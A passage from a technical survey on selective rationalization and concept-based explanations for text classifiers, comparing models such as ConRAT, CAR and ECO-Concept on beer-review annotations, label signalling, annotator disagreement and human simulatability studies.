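| Short | Three stages | 90.6% | 46.5 | 59.8 | 48.1 | 28.7 | 27.5 | 68.3 |
| Long | Ordinary | 91.7% | 42.4 | 57.7 | 37.0 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 61.4 |
| Long | No ratings | – | 45.0 | 62.0 | 43.1 | 20.7 | 38.7 | 60.7 |
| Long | Three stages | 91.7% | 45.6 | 63.5 | 41.6 | 26.3 | 26.0 | 70.9 |

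The three-stage procedure improved the phrases considerably in the short setting and slightly in the long one, with almost no change in accuracy. The five aspect scores in the first row average 30.0, not the reported 34.4, so the row contains an error. Whichever figure is wrong, the gain from three stages is at least 12 points.

The smaller gain for long selections fits the theory, because every word then belongs to one of the five selections and the predictor always receives the whole review. Having enough concepts to cover the text may therefore protect against interlocking, though the explanation then leaves nothing out. Part of the gain for short selections may come from the first stage, when those models used long selections and could learn from more of the text.

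In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) object that interlocking can still occur in the first stage and produce a poor predictor. Their method, GenSPP, creates many generators and trains a new predictor for each. It then combines and randomly alters the most successful generators to make new ones. In the example above, GenSPP would compare a loss of 1 for a generator that selects taste with a loss of 2 for one that selects look, whereas ordinary training, stuck with the look predictor, compares losses of 10 and 2.

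GenSPP selected better highlights than several competing methods, with similar accuracy, on an artificial dataset and a hate-speech dataset. But it has to train a new predictor for every candidate generator, and Ruggeri and Signorelli tested it only with single selections. With several concepts, the search would have many more combinations to explore.

### Finding the topics without any ratings

In both settings, the generator that never used a rating matched the annotations better on average than the one trained in the ordinary way. Agreement with human topics can therefore come from the structure of the text, such as the order in which beer reviewers usually discuss them. Li and colleagues also matched each concept to an aspect in whichever way gave the highest F1, which helped all the models' scores.

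The three-stage model was mainly better at finding the general verdict. With short selections, its F1 for verdict sentences was 68.3, compared with 24.3 for the model without ratings. On the other four aspects, it averaged 41.0 and the model without ratings averaged 39.1. With long selections, the model without ratings did slightly better on those four, at 41.1 against 39.4. Verdicts such as "I would not buy it again" help to predict the rating but don't explain it.

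Even the final generator in the three-stage procedure learns from the ratings only indirectly, through the frozen network that compares its phrases. A high F1 score is therefore weak evidence that a model learned its topics from the ratings.

### One label fits many sets of concepts

A single overall label does not determine which concepts a model should find. One model might divide a review into look, smell and taste. Another might use one concept for the strongest praise and another for the worst complaint, whatever their topic. If both predict the ratings equally well, the prediction loss does not favor either. When Antognini and Faltings removed ConRAT's overlap penalty, its accuracy rose slightly, from 89.6% to 91.1%, but agreement with the annotations fell by about a third.

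The label also provides less guidance as a model finds more evidence. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a food review that contains "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half alone shows that the review is positive. Suppose each half adds 3 to the difference between the positive and negative scores. With neither half, the probability of "positive" is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. One half raises the probability to 0.95 and lowers the loss to 0.05. Adding the other half lowers the loss by less than 0.05, even though it is just as favourable.

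Liu and colleagues also found this effect in real beer reviews, where completing a mostly correct selection barely lowered the loss. In a model with five concepts, the label may therefore strongly influence the first one or two phrases and hardly affect the rest. The overlap and diversity penalties then largely determine what the remaining concepts select. Adding concepts makes the explanation more likely to cover a topic the reader cares about, but the label determines a smaller share of the explanation.

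The proposed remedy replaces the prediction loss in the generator's training with an objective that rewards selecting text for which the predictor's network produces a vector with a large norm. Features the network has learned to use should produce such a vector, while unfamiliar text should produce one close to zero. A second favourable phrase can therefore still count after the prediction is nearly certain. On four text datasets, this method selected better rationales than the usual objective and several improved versions of it. It could help a model with several concepts find more of the evidence, but it would not determine how to divide that evidence among the concepts.

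### Topics that rise and fall together

Correlated ratings can lead a model to select the wrong sentences from the start of training. In Yu and colleagues' tests on beer reviews, a model learning to predict the feel rating selected sentences about smell in more than 20% of reviews during the first six passes through the data. If the predictor adapts to such sentences early, interlocking can make the mistake permanent.

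A stronger version of the test added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review. In the most extreme case, the mark agreed with the rating 80% of the time, which made it a worse clue than the right passage. Yet when predicting the smell rating, the basic model selected the opening sentence in 99.9% of reviews, and its F1 was 3.4. When the mark agreed with the rating only 70% of the time, the model selected that sentence in 12.6% of reviews, and its F1 was 63.4. A2R did better than the basic model at 80% agreement, with an F1 of 53.2.

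Antognini and Faltings suggest that using several concepts reduces the effect of such correlations, although they acknowledge that nothing prevents ConRAT from learning them. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having several concepts, because the models had different tasks. Each competing model had to explain the rating of one aspect, so selecting a phrase about look was a mistake when it was explaining the smell rating. ConRAT explained the overall rating, for which a phrase about look is legitimate evidence, and another concept could select the phrase about smell.

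With several concepts, correlated topics also make the weights hard to determine. Suppose the look and taste phrases both score +2 in every training review with a positive label and −2 in every one with a negative label. Weights of 0.5 for look and 1.0 for taste then give the same totals as weights of 1.0 and 0.5. But the two pairs disagree on a beautiful beer that tastes bad, which scores +2 for look and −2 for taste. The first pair gives −1 and a negative label, while the second gives +1 and a positive label. A reader who sees the contributions under the first pair might conclude that taste matters twice as much as look, even though the training data fit both pairs equally well.

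Selection can also create correlations that are absent from the data. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the generator happens to select a full stop in 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones. The predictor can then use a selected full stop as a sign of a positive review. Joint training rewards the generator for widening this difference, so the correlation reinforces itself.

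*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem by training a predictor on random selections of about 10% of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, so they contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training data. The experiment shows that a predictor can easily learn from meaningless text, but it is weaker evidence that generators create patterns that generalise to new reviews.

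To fix this, Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a second generator that searches each review for text that makes the predictor give the wrong label. They then train the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative by giving each label a probability of 0.5. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select one from a negative review and expose the mistake. Adding the attacker improved the basic model's F1 in all nine beer settings, by up to 9 points.

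The attacker can also find real praise in a negative review. Even if it finds the same praise as often as the generator does, the predictor still gives that praise a probability of 0.75, because its training targets are an equal mix of 1 and 0.5. This may be acceptable when one passage has to justify one label. In a model like ConRAT, however, praise in a negative review is part of the explanation, so training the predictor to discount it would distort the balance between the phrases.

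### Signalling the label through the selection

The generator reads the whole text, so it can work out the label and select words that encode it for the predictor. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator that contains an ordinary classifier, which reads a review and decides on a label. The generator then selects the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor can recover the label from the number of words, so the model is as accurate as the classifier inside the generator, but the selected words don't explain its decision.

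ConRAT can't vary the number of words it selects, but in the invented review it could select "with a thick, creamy head" to signal a negative label and "a thick, creamy head. Smells" to signal a positive one. Both look like ordinary phrases about the beer's appearance. An average review of 184 words contains 175 ten-word phrases, and signaling two labels takes only two of them, so even one concept is more than enough to signal the label.

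A selection can also look reasonable while hiding the real reason for the label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical reviewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was "only disappointed that it's so short". The generator has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it chooses a negative label and selects "disappointed". The predictor does use that word, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label.

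To see whether selections contain such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a model's decisions from its mask alone, without the words. For film reviews, this network was right 69.1% of the time with the model of Lei and colleagues, where chance was 50%. For news articles in four categories, it was right 41.4% of the time, where chance was 25%. As Jacovi and Goldberg note, this does not prove that the predictor used the signal. The location of the evidence could differ between labels anyway, for instance if favourable reviews more often end with a recommendation.

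ConRAT's teacher may make signalling more likely, because the model is trained to match a network that reads every word. With ten-word phrases, ConRAT's accuracy was 91.3%, almost the same as the teacher's 91.4%. The phrases may have contained enough evidence to achieve this, but accuracy alone cannot rule out signalling.

Selecting more text doesn't solve the problem. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) openly give the generator a predicted label and train it against an adversary so that it leaves no useful information unselected. Zheng and colleagues object that a generator could select all the real evidence plus a signal, and the predictor could use only the signal. The unused evidence would make the explanation look more convincing. Likewise, four sensible phrases could distract a reader from a fifth that determines the label. ConRAT at least calculates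 a separate contribution for each phrase, so someone checking could notice that a phrase full of praise counted heavily against the beer.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps so that the model predicts the label from the full text before selecting a passage. The model then verifies that the passage alone leads to the same label. Because the prediction comes first, the selection cannot determine the label. But the passage is only supporting evidence, and the unselected words may have influenced the decision.

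*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) cuts the document into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, and processes each one separately, so no generator reads the whole document. In the main version, the model scores every excerpt for each label, and the document's score for a label is the highest score any excerpt received for it. The same calculation selects and classifies, so an excerpt can't carry hidden information about text elsewhere. MIL-BERT was slightly more accurate than an ordinary BERT classifier at sorting newsgroup messages (85.3% against 84.8%), but did worse at labelling European Union legal acts, with an F1 of 69.2 against 73.1.

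This design would need changes to explain a beer review with several phrases. An excerpt of 256 tokens could contain an entire review, and the main version selects one excerpt per label instead of one per topic. Cadigan and colleagues average the three highest-scoring excerpts for each label when judging the political bias of news outlets. But neighbouring excerpts share three-quarters of their text, and the model has no overlap penalty, so it could select three near-copies.

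Keeping the labels from the generator also prevents signalling. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a selection could serve as an honest summary if the generator had no access to the task, but they knew of no model with this property. The generator that Li and colleagues trained without ratings comes close, since it had no label to signal. However, they only compared its phrases with the annotations. Training a predictor on its selections would show how much accuracy is lost when the generator has no labels.

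## Tests against passages marked by people

Researchers usually measure plausibility, or whether a model's phrases make sense to people, by comparing the phrases with passages that people have marked. Most of the models described so far have a score of this kind, but the tests differ so much in design that the same score can mean quite different things.

### ConRAT on beer reviews

Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on 50,000 beer reviews, using only the overall rating. They trained ten concepts, kept the five that overlapped least, and decided by hand which concept best fitted each of five aspects: look, smell, feel, taste and the overall verdict. Then they compared the phrases with the passages marked in the 994 annotated reviews.

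The competing models select one passage of the same length. Antognini and Faltings trained each of them five times, once per aspect rating, and compared the passage that explained the smell rating, for example, with the sentences about smell. The strongest competitor was InvRAT, which tries to ignore words that are only coincidentally linked to the rating. The F1 scores were:

| Words per phrase | Model | Look | Smell | Feel | Taste | Verdict | Mean |
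| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | ConRAT | 55.3 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 42.4 | 60.7 | 44.9 |
| 20 | InvRAT | 49.6 | 26.9 | 24.1 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 34.8 |
| 10 | ConRAT | 34.8 | 22.7 | 17.3 | 20.3 | 44.9 | 28.0 |
| 10 | InvRAT | 36.3 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 25.5 |
| 5 | ConRAT | 19.6 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 10.8 | 32.2 | 17.5 |
| 5 | InvRAT | 20.8 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 | 24.4 | 18.1 |

ConRAT's lead is large at 20 words, small at 10 and gone at 5. Part of the lead comes from verdict sentences, which give few reasons. Without them, ConRAT averages 40.9 against 33.8 at 20 words, 23.8 against 21.8 at 10, and 13.9 against 16.5 at 5.

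The scores rise with length mainly because longer phrases cover more of the marked text. ConRAT's recall rises from 10.9% at 5 words to 42.0% at 20, while its precision rises only from 46.6% to 50.0%. At every length, about half of the selected words are outside the sentences about the right aspect. The published precision and recall imply that the marked taste passages average about 33 words, so even a perfectly placed five-word phrase could not score much above 26. On precision, which *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) treats as the key measure for rationales, ConRAT leads InvRAT by 8.2 points at 20 words, 1.0 at 10 and 0.2 at 5.

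ConRAT also predicted the overall rating more accurately, at 90.4% to 91.4%, while no single-passage model exceeded 85.6%. But its predictor received five phrases instead of one passage. It is fairer to compare ConRAT's five-word phrases with the competitors' 20-word passages. ConRAT was still 90.4% accurate in that test, and if it kept five concepts, its predictor received 25 words, only slightly more than theirs. Several short phrases may therefore predict a rating better than one passage of similar total length. Both ConRAT and the competitor that reached 85.6% had the help of a teacher. These accuracies do not measure which explanation is better for a reader.

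Antognini and Faltings also tested whether ConRAT could predict if a reviewer liked each aspect, although it had never received the aspect ratings. With five-word phrases, its predictions were correct 92% to 94% of the time for look, smell, feel and taste. With 20-word phrases, which matched the annotations best, they were correct only 68% to 81% of the time. The drop, which the paper doesn't explain, suggests that a phrase can come from the right part of the review without helping the model reliably predict the opinion expressed there.

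### Evidence for and against a label

Antognini and Faltings also tested ConRAT on Amazon reviews of electronics in which the reviewers had listed "pros:" and "cons:". The first 50 words after each heading served as the marked passage. In a positive review, the pros support the label and the cons oppose it. It is an advantage that the marks come from the reviewers, but the 50-word cut-off is arbitrary.

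All the phrases had 30 words, and ConRAT had no teacher. In the versions with several concepts, Antognini and Faltings kept the two that overlapped least:

| Model | Accuracy | F1, supporting passage | F1, opposing passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConRAT, one concept | 75.5% | 41.3 | – |
| ConRAT, two concepts | 75.3% | 24.6 | 6.5 |
| ConRAT, two kept from four | 75.3% | 33.9 | 21.6 |
| ConRAT, two kept from six | 75.4% | 36.6 | 23.6 |
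| CAR | 73.6% | 24.2 | 32.2 |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 75.5% | 23.8 | – |

ConRAT found the supporting passage best when it used a single concept. This suggests that one phrase is better than several for someone who only wants to see the main support for a label. With more concepts, ConRAT also found some of the opposing evidence, but nothing in its training requires any concept to cover that evidence.

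Chang and colleagues designed Class-wise Adversarial Rationalization (CAR) to find evidence on both sides. It trains three networks for each label. For "negative", one generator selects text from negative reviews, another selects text from positive reviews, and a discriminator estimates which kind of review each selection came from. Training rewards both generators when the discriminator decides that their text came from a negative review.

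Suppose "stale" occurs in 30% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones, and the two kinds are equally common. If the first generator always selects the word, the second can select it in at most 5% of its reviews. The discriminator can then give a selected "stale" a probability of 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86 of coming from a negative review. A comma occurs in almost every review, so the second generator can select commas as often as the first, and the probability stays at 0.5. A secret code of commas and full stops is therefore useless. Chang and colleagues prove, for a simplified case in which words occur independently, that the first generator does best by selecting words that are much more common with its label.

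CAR's scores vary greatly between studies. In Chang and colleagues' test on electronics reviews, its F1 was 46.4 for supporting evidence and 23.1 for opposing evidence. In the ConRAT paper, its F1 was 24.2 for supporting evidence and 32.2 for opposing evidence. The two studies used different collections of reviews, and Chang and colleagues let CAR select about 20% of each review instead of one block of 30 words. A method's score in one paper is therefore a poor guide to its score in another.

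On beer reviews, CAR scored higher than Lei and colleagues' model for look (59.9 against 56.2) and feel (50.9 against 47.5) but much lower for smell (40.1 against 57.3). Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the marked passages about smell often mix praise and criticism. CAR is meant to leave out the criticism when it explains a positive smell rating, but the annotators marked everything about smell, which lowers its recall.

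### Which parts of ConRAT matter

Antognini and Faltings removed parts of ConRAT one at a time, using five concepts of ten words and no pruning:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 89.6% | 47.6% | 19.2% | 26.9 |
| No overlap penalty | 91.1% | 31.5% | 13.2% | 18.4 |
| No diversity penalty | 90.9% | 34.5% | 11.7% | 17.0 |
| Every concept always present | 89.7% | 43.1% | 15.0% | 21.4 |
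| No teacher | 86.5% | 45.3% | 19.7% | 27.0 |

Both penalties improve the match with the annotations and slightly reduce accuracy. Antognini and Faltings attribute the higher accuracy without them to spurious correlations. A simpler explanation may be that, without the penalties, several concepts can select the strongest evidence, which helps prediction. The F1 score would then be low almost automatically, because the test compares the five concepts with five different aspects. If three concepts select the same sentence about taste, at most one of them can match its aspect. The drop in F1 without the penalties shows that they spread the phrases across topics, but it doesn't show that they improve the model's reasons.

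The teacher has the opposite effect, raising accuracy by about three points but leaving the match with the annotations unchanged. Either accuracy or plausibility can therefore improve without the other.

The number of concepts matters too. In each case below, the final explanation has five:

| Concepts trained | Accuracy, 20 words | F1, 20 words | Accuracy, 10 words | F1, 10 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
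| 5 | 91.0% | 41.4 | 89.6% | 26.9 |
| 10 | 91.4% | 44.9 | 91.3% | 28.0 |
| 20 | 90.2% | 32.8 | 91.1% | 20.7 |

ConRAT beats InvRAT at both phrase lengths even with five concepts and no pruning, so the result does not depend on training ten concepts. But someone applying ConRAT to a new kind of text would struggle to choose the number of concepts. With ten-word phrases, accuracy is nearly the same for ten and twenty concepts, while F1 differs by more than seven points. Measuring F1 requires annotations, which the texts ConRAT is meant for do not have.

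### EDUCE and the Multi-Target Masker

Bouchacourt and Denoyer found that EDUCE, which predicts from a row of zeros and ones, was less accurate than a similar recurrent network that reads the full text. That network was right 98.75% of the time on encyclopedia entries, 1.75 points better than EDUCE, and 92.1% of the time on news articles, 4.6 points better. Most of the gap remained without the concept loss, so predicting from zeros and ones is probably the main cause. The concept loss lowered accuracy slightly, but it cut the average number of concepts present in a news article from 5.2 to 2.4, which makes the explanation much shorter.

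In their main beer experiment, Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained EDUCE on all five ratings and measured what share of each concept's words came from sentences about each aspect. For one concept, 97.1% of the words came from sentences about look, and for another, 92.4% came from sentences about smell. Two others were mostly about feel (78.2% and 68.4%). A concept with phrases such as "coffee and chocolate flavors" was split between smell (55.8%) and taste (40.6%), which people often describe in the same words.

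When trained on one aspect at a time, EDUCE had a precision of 81% for look, 79% for smell and 50% for feel. Lei and colleagues' model did much better on all three while selecting more text. For feel, some training runs of EDUCE produced a concept whose phrases contained numbers, such as "12 ounce bottle". These phrases were consistent with one another but unrelated to how the beer felt.

The Multi-Target Masker learns from more information, because it is given a separate rating for each aspect. Antognini and colleagues measured a precision of 96.7% for look, 96.6% for smell and 81.7% for feel. On average, this is only 1.1 points higher than the precision of Lei and colleagues' model, but the Masker learned all the aspects at once from unfiltered reviews. Lei and colleagues' model needed separate training for each aspect, on reviews filtered to weaken the correlations between ratings.

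Antognini and colleagues also measured topic coherence, which needs no annotations. It takes the words most strongly associated with a topic and checks how often pairs of them occur together. For words x and y, the score is

log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] / −log p(x, y)

If "caramel" and "malt" each occur in 20% of texts and occur together in 10%, the score is 0.92 / 2.30 = 0.40. Unrelated words score 0, and words that always occur together score 1. The Masker averaged 0.295 on beer reviews and 0.432 on hotel reviews, compared with 0.252 and 0.360 for the best competing method.

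However, a model that scores well on coherence can still highlight the wrong words. That competitor, an attention model, had a precision of only 33% to 51%, measured as the share of its selected words that were about the right aspect. A sparser attention model had a much lower coherence on beer reviews, 0.150, but a precision of 43% to 87%. Coherence describes a topic's vocabulary across the whole collection, whereas a reader sees the words selected in one review.

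### ECO-Concept and its automatic scores

Sun and colleagues tested ECO-Concept on seven kinds of text. They report its accuracy alongside three automatic scores for its 20 concepts: the share with a clear meaning, the share that differ from the others, and a coherence score for each concept's ten most active words.

| Texts | Accuracy, RoBERTa | Accuracy, ECO-Concept | Clear meaning | Distinct | Coherence |
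| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant reviews | 68.2% | 69.7% | 60% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Beer reviews | 88.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 75% | 0.49 |
| Hotel reviews | 98.1% | 98.1% | 75% | 70% | 0.48 |
| Film reviews | 93.7% | 93.7% | 65% | 65% | 0.52 |
| News articles | 94.1% | 94.1% | 70% | 65% | 0.54 |
| Real and fake news on Twitter | 82.8% | 82.8% | 60% | 60% | 0.55 |
| Scientific citations | 85.8% | 86.0% | 60% | 50% | 0.52 |

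Unlike EDUCE, ECO-Concept loses no accuracy. Its classifier receives 20 totals instead of ten zeros and ones, and RoBERTa's word vectors already contain information from the whole text. Depending on the task, three to eight of its 20 concepts had no clear meaning but still contributed to the label.

A language model judged whether each concept had a clear meaning, using the same prompt that guides ECO-Concept's training. This gives ECO-Concept an advantage over its competitors, which did not train with that prompt. Sun and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with the language model's summaries, and the ratings ranged from 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5, so the summaries seem reasonable. The shares of concepts judged clear are coarse, since a single concept changes them by five points.

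On scientific citations, removing one of the two losses that shape the concepts lowered the share of concepts with a clear meaning from 55% to 25% (consistency loss) or 15% (distinctiveness loss), while accuracy fell by less than one point. On beer reviews, removing either loss hardly changed the share. These versions appear to have been trained before the language model gave feedback, which then raised the share for beer from 70% to 85%. Training for the same additional time without that feedback made some of the scores worse.

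Sun and colleagues did not compare ECO-Concept with ConRAT or measure how well ECO-Concept's highlights match the annotated beer sentences. ECO-Concept would probably do poorly on that test because the words it highlights are often scattered. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes a selection method that favours neighbouring words and matches the beer annotations better than competing methods do, arguably because people tend to mark adjacent words. Any F1 score therefore depends partly on whether the highlighted words are next to each other.

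### Weaknesses of the beer test

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) treats overlap with human annotations as a robust measure of whether a model has found what causes a label, arguing that annotators look at the causes when they assign the label. This argument doesn't apply to the beer reviews, because McAuley and colleagues had people mark only the topic of each sentence.

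For example, one EDUCE concept selected phrases such as "12 ounce bottle acquired in a trade" and "2004 vintage: pours", which describe where the beer came from or how the review begins. Yet 45.3% of the words it selected counted as correct for look, presumably because many reviewers mention the bottle and the colour in the same sentence.

Matching concepts to aspects after training also inflates a model's scores. Antognini and Faltings did this matching by hand. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes another method, COCKATIEL, for which the concept chosen for each aspect is the one with the highest F1 across all the annotated reviews. This uses the same annotations to choose the concept and to score it, and with many concepts to choose from, some will match an aspect fairly well by luck. A stricter test would choose the concepts on half of the annotated reviews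 and score them on the other half.

The competing models in the ConRAT test had no such choice because each had to explain a particular rating. Their task was also different, and correlated ratings could easily lead them to select the wrong sentences. A more direct comparison would train every model on the overall rating and give each the same number of words. The verdict column comes closest to this because all the models learned that aspect from the overall rating. ConRAT did better there at every length, but its verdict phrase was still chosen as the best fit among five.

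Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* reports results for Lei and colleagues' basic method over repeated training runs. The method's F1 was 60.0 for look, with a standard deviation of 1.2, but 43.5 for smell, with a standard deviation of 21.7. Antognini and Faltings give a single figure for each model, so a lead of 2.5 points at ten words is weak evidence.

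Comparing scores across papers is harder still. Jiang and colleagues report a mean F1 of 88.8 for MARE, about twice ConRAT's best result. But MARE was trained with a separate label for each aspect, on reviews filtered to reduce correlations, and its mean F1 covers only look, smell and feel.

Reviews are unusually easy to divide into topics. Many beer reviewers write "appearance:", "smell:" and "taste:" before each part, or just "a:", "s:" and "t:", and the Amazon test used only reviews with headings for pros and cons. A model can learn from these headings where a topic begins. A court judgment or a medical report may discuss one issue in several places and several issues in one sentence. EDUCE and ECO-Concept have been tested on news and other texts, but those tests did not compare the models' phrases with passages marked by people.

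### When people mark different words

The two beer experts agreed almost perfectly, but they only had to say what each sentence was about. People agree much less when they have to mark the words that justify a label. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, examined two collections of social media posts in which several people had labelled each post and marked their reasons. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means chance, and the overlap between annotators, which is the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked:

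| Posts | Annotators per post | Alpha, labels | Alpha, marked words | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, hate speech | 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Portuguese, offensive comments | 2 experts | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to an F1 of about 52, and one of 0.67 to about 80. An annotator would get roughly these scores if their marks were scored against another annotator's. A model with an F1 of 50 on the English posts might therefore agree with an annotator about as well as another person does.

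Researchers usually merge the marks by majority vote, which hides disagreement. Two annotators labeled one English post hate speech and marked words about immigration, religion and politics. The third labeled it merely offensive and also marked the insult "idiot". The majority vote drops "idiot", although that word may be why the third annotator chose a different label.

The method of merging annotators' marks can also change a model's score. In *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification* (2026), Tsukamoto and Li trained the same kind of model on the English posts with differently merged marks, then scored each version against the three annotators' marks. F1 was 53.1 when training used only words that all three had marked, 56.2 with a majority vote, and 57.9 with every word that anyone had marked. Averaging the marks gave the lowest F1,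 44.8, but the highest accuracy, 69.7%, compared with 67.6% to 68.5% for the other three methods. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Outside hate speech, too, people's reasons can differ even when their labels match. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes people judging whether a statement fits a text and whether it fits an image. One annotator chose "contradiction" for the text because a girl was playing instead of learning a new program, and for the image because her parents were missing. In 14 of 850 pairs of explanations, the reason stayed the same but the label changed. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), a study of similar judgements about text, found that people who reason alike are likely to choose the same label, but that choosing the same label is a weaker sign of having reasoned alike.

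This matters for models that select several phrases, because the scoring rule can decide whether they look better or worse than a single passage. Suppose three people mark the reasons for the negative label in the invented beer review. Two mark "thin and sour, with a stale finish", which has seven words, and the third marks "I would not buy it again", which has six. One model selects only the taste phrase and another selects both:

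| Correct answer | F1, taste phrase only | F1, both phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words marked by a majority | 100 | 70 |
| Words marked by anyone | 70 | 100 |

Both rules are valid. The majority vote keeps the reason most people share, while the other rule keeps every reason that someone found convincing. The second rule is better suited to a model that gives several phrases, but it requires annotations that preserve the minority's reasons.

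### What a match can show

A good match with human marks shows that a model's phrases fall where people would look for a topic or a reason. The comparison can expose a concept that selects bottle sizes, or five concepts that all select the same sentence. ConRAT's scores are good evidence that its penalties lead it to recognisable topics in beer reviews, at least with longer phrases, but much weaker evidence that it learned those topics from the ratings. In Li and colleagues' tests of a different model, a generator trained without ratings matched the human marks for look, smell, feel and taste about as well as their full three-stage model.

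A match also does not show that the model used the phrase as a person would. Among the models that Muscato and colleagues trained on the English posts, the one that agreed best with the annotators had an F1 of 68.1. Deleting its highlighted words lowered the probability of its label by 0.41 on average. The drop was 0.48 for another model with an F1 of only 50.4, so by this measure that model's highlights mattered more to its prediction. But when the models received only their highlighted words, the first model's confidence fell less. The two tests of faithfulness therefore ranked the models differently, and plausibility did not show which model's explanations were more faithful.

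## Experiments on what readers understand from the phrases

The people who marked the beer reviews never saw the phrases a model had selected. To find out what readers understand from those phrases, researchers have to show people the phrases and ask questions. Most questions have been about the phrases themselves, such as which topic a phrase describes. Fewer have been about the model's decision, even though the phrases are meant to explain it.

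### Recognising the topic and the opinion

Antognini and Faltings tested ConRAT's phrases on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw one phrase from a beer review, with the rest of the review hidden, and guessed which of the five aspects it described and whether the opinion was positive or negative. An answer counted as correct only if both guesses were right, so random guessing would be correct 10% of the time. The phrases came from ConRAT and four competing models, with 100 phrases per model for each aspect at each of three lengths, or 7,500 in total.

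Overall, ConRAT's phrases had the highest success rate, followed by InvRAT's. Workers had the most trouble with smell and feel, whichever model selected the phrase. Antognini and Faltings suggest that people confused these aspects with taste. The paper doesn't say how many workers took part. With 500 phrases per model at each length, a success rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

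The combined score depends more on recognising the topic than on recognising the opinion. A worker who always recognised the topic but guessed the opinion would succeed half the time, while one who did the reverse would succeed only a fifth of the time. In the invented beer review, "Smells faintly of caramel" is about smell, but it is hard to tell whether the reviewer liked it. Topics are also easy to recognise when the phrase includes a heading such as "smell:", which many beer reviewers write.

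The correct answer came from the reviewer's own rating of the aspect, not from the model. If ConRAT selected "thin and sour" but counted it in the beer's favour, a worker who answered "taste, negative" would still be marked correct, despite having misunderstood what the model did with the phrase. The test therefore measures how well a phrase conveys the reviewer's opinion on a topic, not how well the reader understands the model.

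The test also presents phrases one at a time. No worker saw all five phrases from a review together, weighed praise for the look against complaints about the taste, or predicted the overall rating. The test therefore doesn't measure the main advantage of several phrases, which is that they cover more topics, or their main drawback, the extra reading. It does penalise repetition. If the look concept selects the sentence about taste, the worker answers "taste" and the phrase counts as a failure. A good result is therefore evidence that each concept selects recognisable text about its own topic, which a set of phrases needs to be useful.

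Sun and colleagues asked a similar question about ECO-Concept, the model whose concepts a language model helps to shape. They recruited 42 people through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each question showed four texts with highlighted words, and participants had to find the intruder among three texts from the same concept. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Three people answered each question, and the questions covered all 20 concepts, which gives 60 answers per method for each kind of text. The table compares ECO-Concept with the best of three other methods that find concepts without annotations.

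| Texts | Intruder found, ECO-Concept | Intruder found, best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant reviews | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Beer reviews | 75.0% | 63.3% |
| Hotel reviews | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Film reviews | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| News articles | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Real and fake news on Twitter | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Scientific citations | 70.0% | 68.3% |

ECO-Concept did best on every kind of text, but on Twitter and scientific citations it led by only one answer out of 60. A language model's judgments of these concepts' clarity poorly predicted which texts people would do well on. The model judged the largest share of concepts clear for beer reviews, yet people found fewer intruders there than on any other texts except citations. Beer reviews all discuss the same few topics, which may make an intruder harder to spot even when each concept has a clear meaning.

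The same 42 people also rated the concepts from 1 to 5 for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. ECO-Concept received the highest average rating on all four for every kind of text. However, the raters saw only the three texts where each concept was most active, together with a written summary. A concept can look clear in those three texts and still highlight odd words in an ordinary review.

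### Predicting what the model decided

A more direct test of an explanation is how well it helps someone predict the model's output, which is called forward simulatability. Sun and colleagues ran this test with 24 people on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first labelled each text themselves. They then received the explanation from one of four methods, predicted the model's label and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

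| Explanation | Beer, correct | Beer, confidence | News, correct | News, confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Concept-SHAP | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

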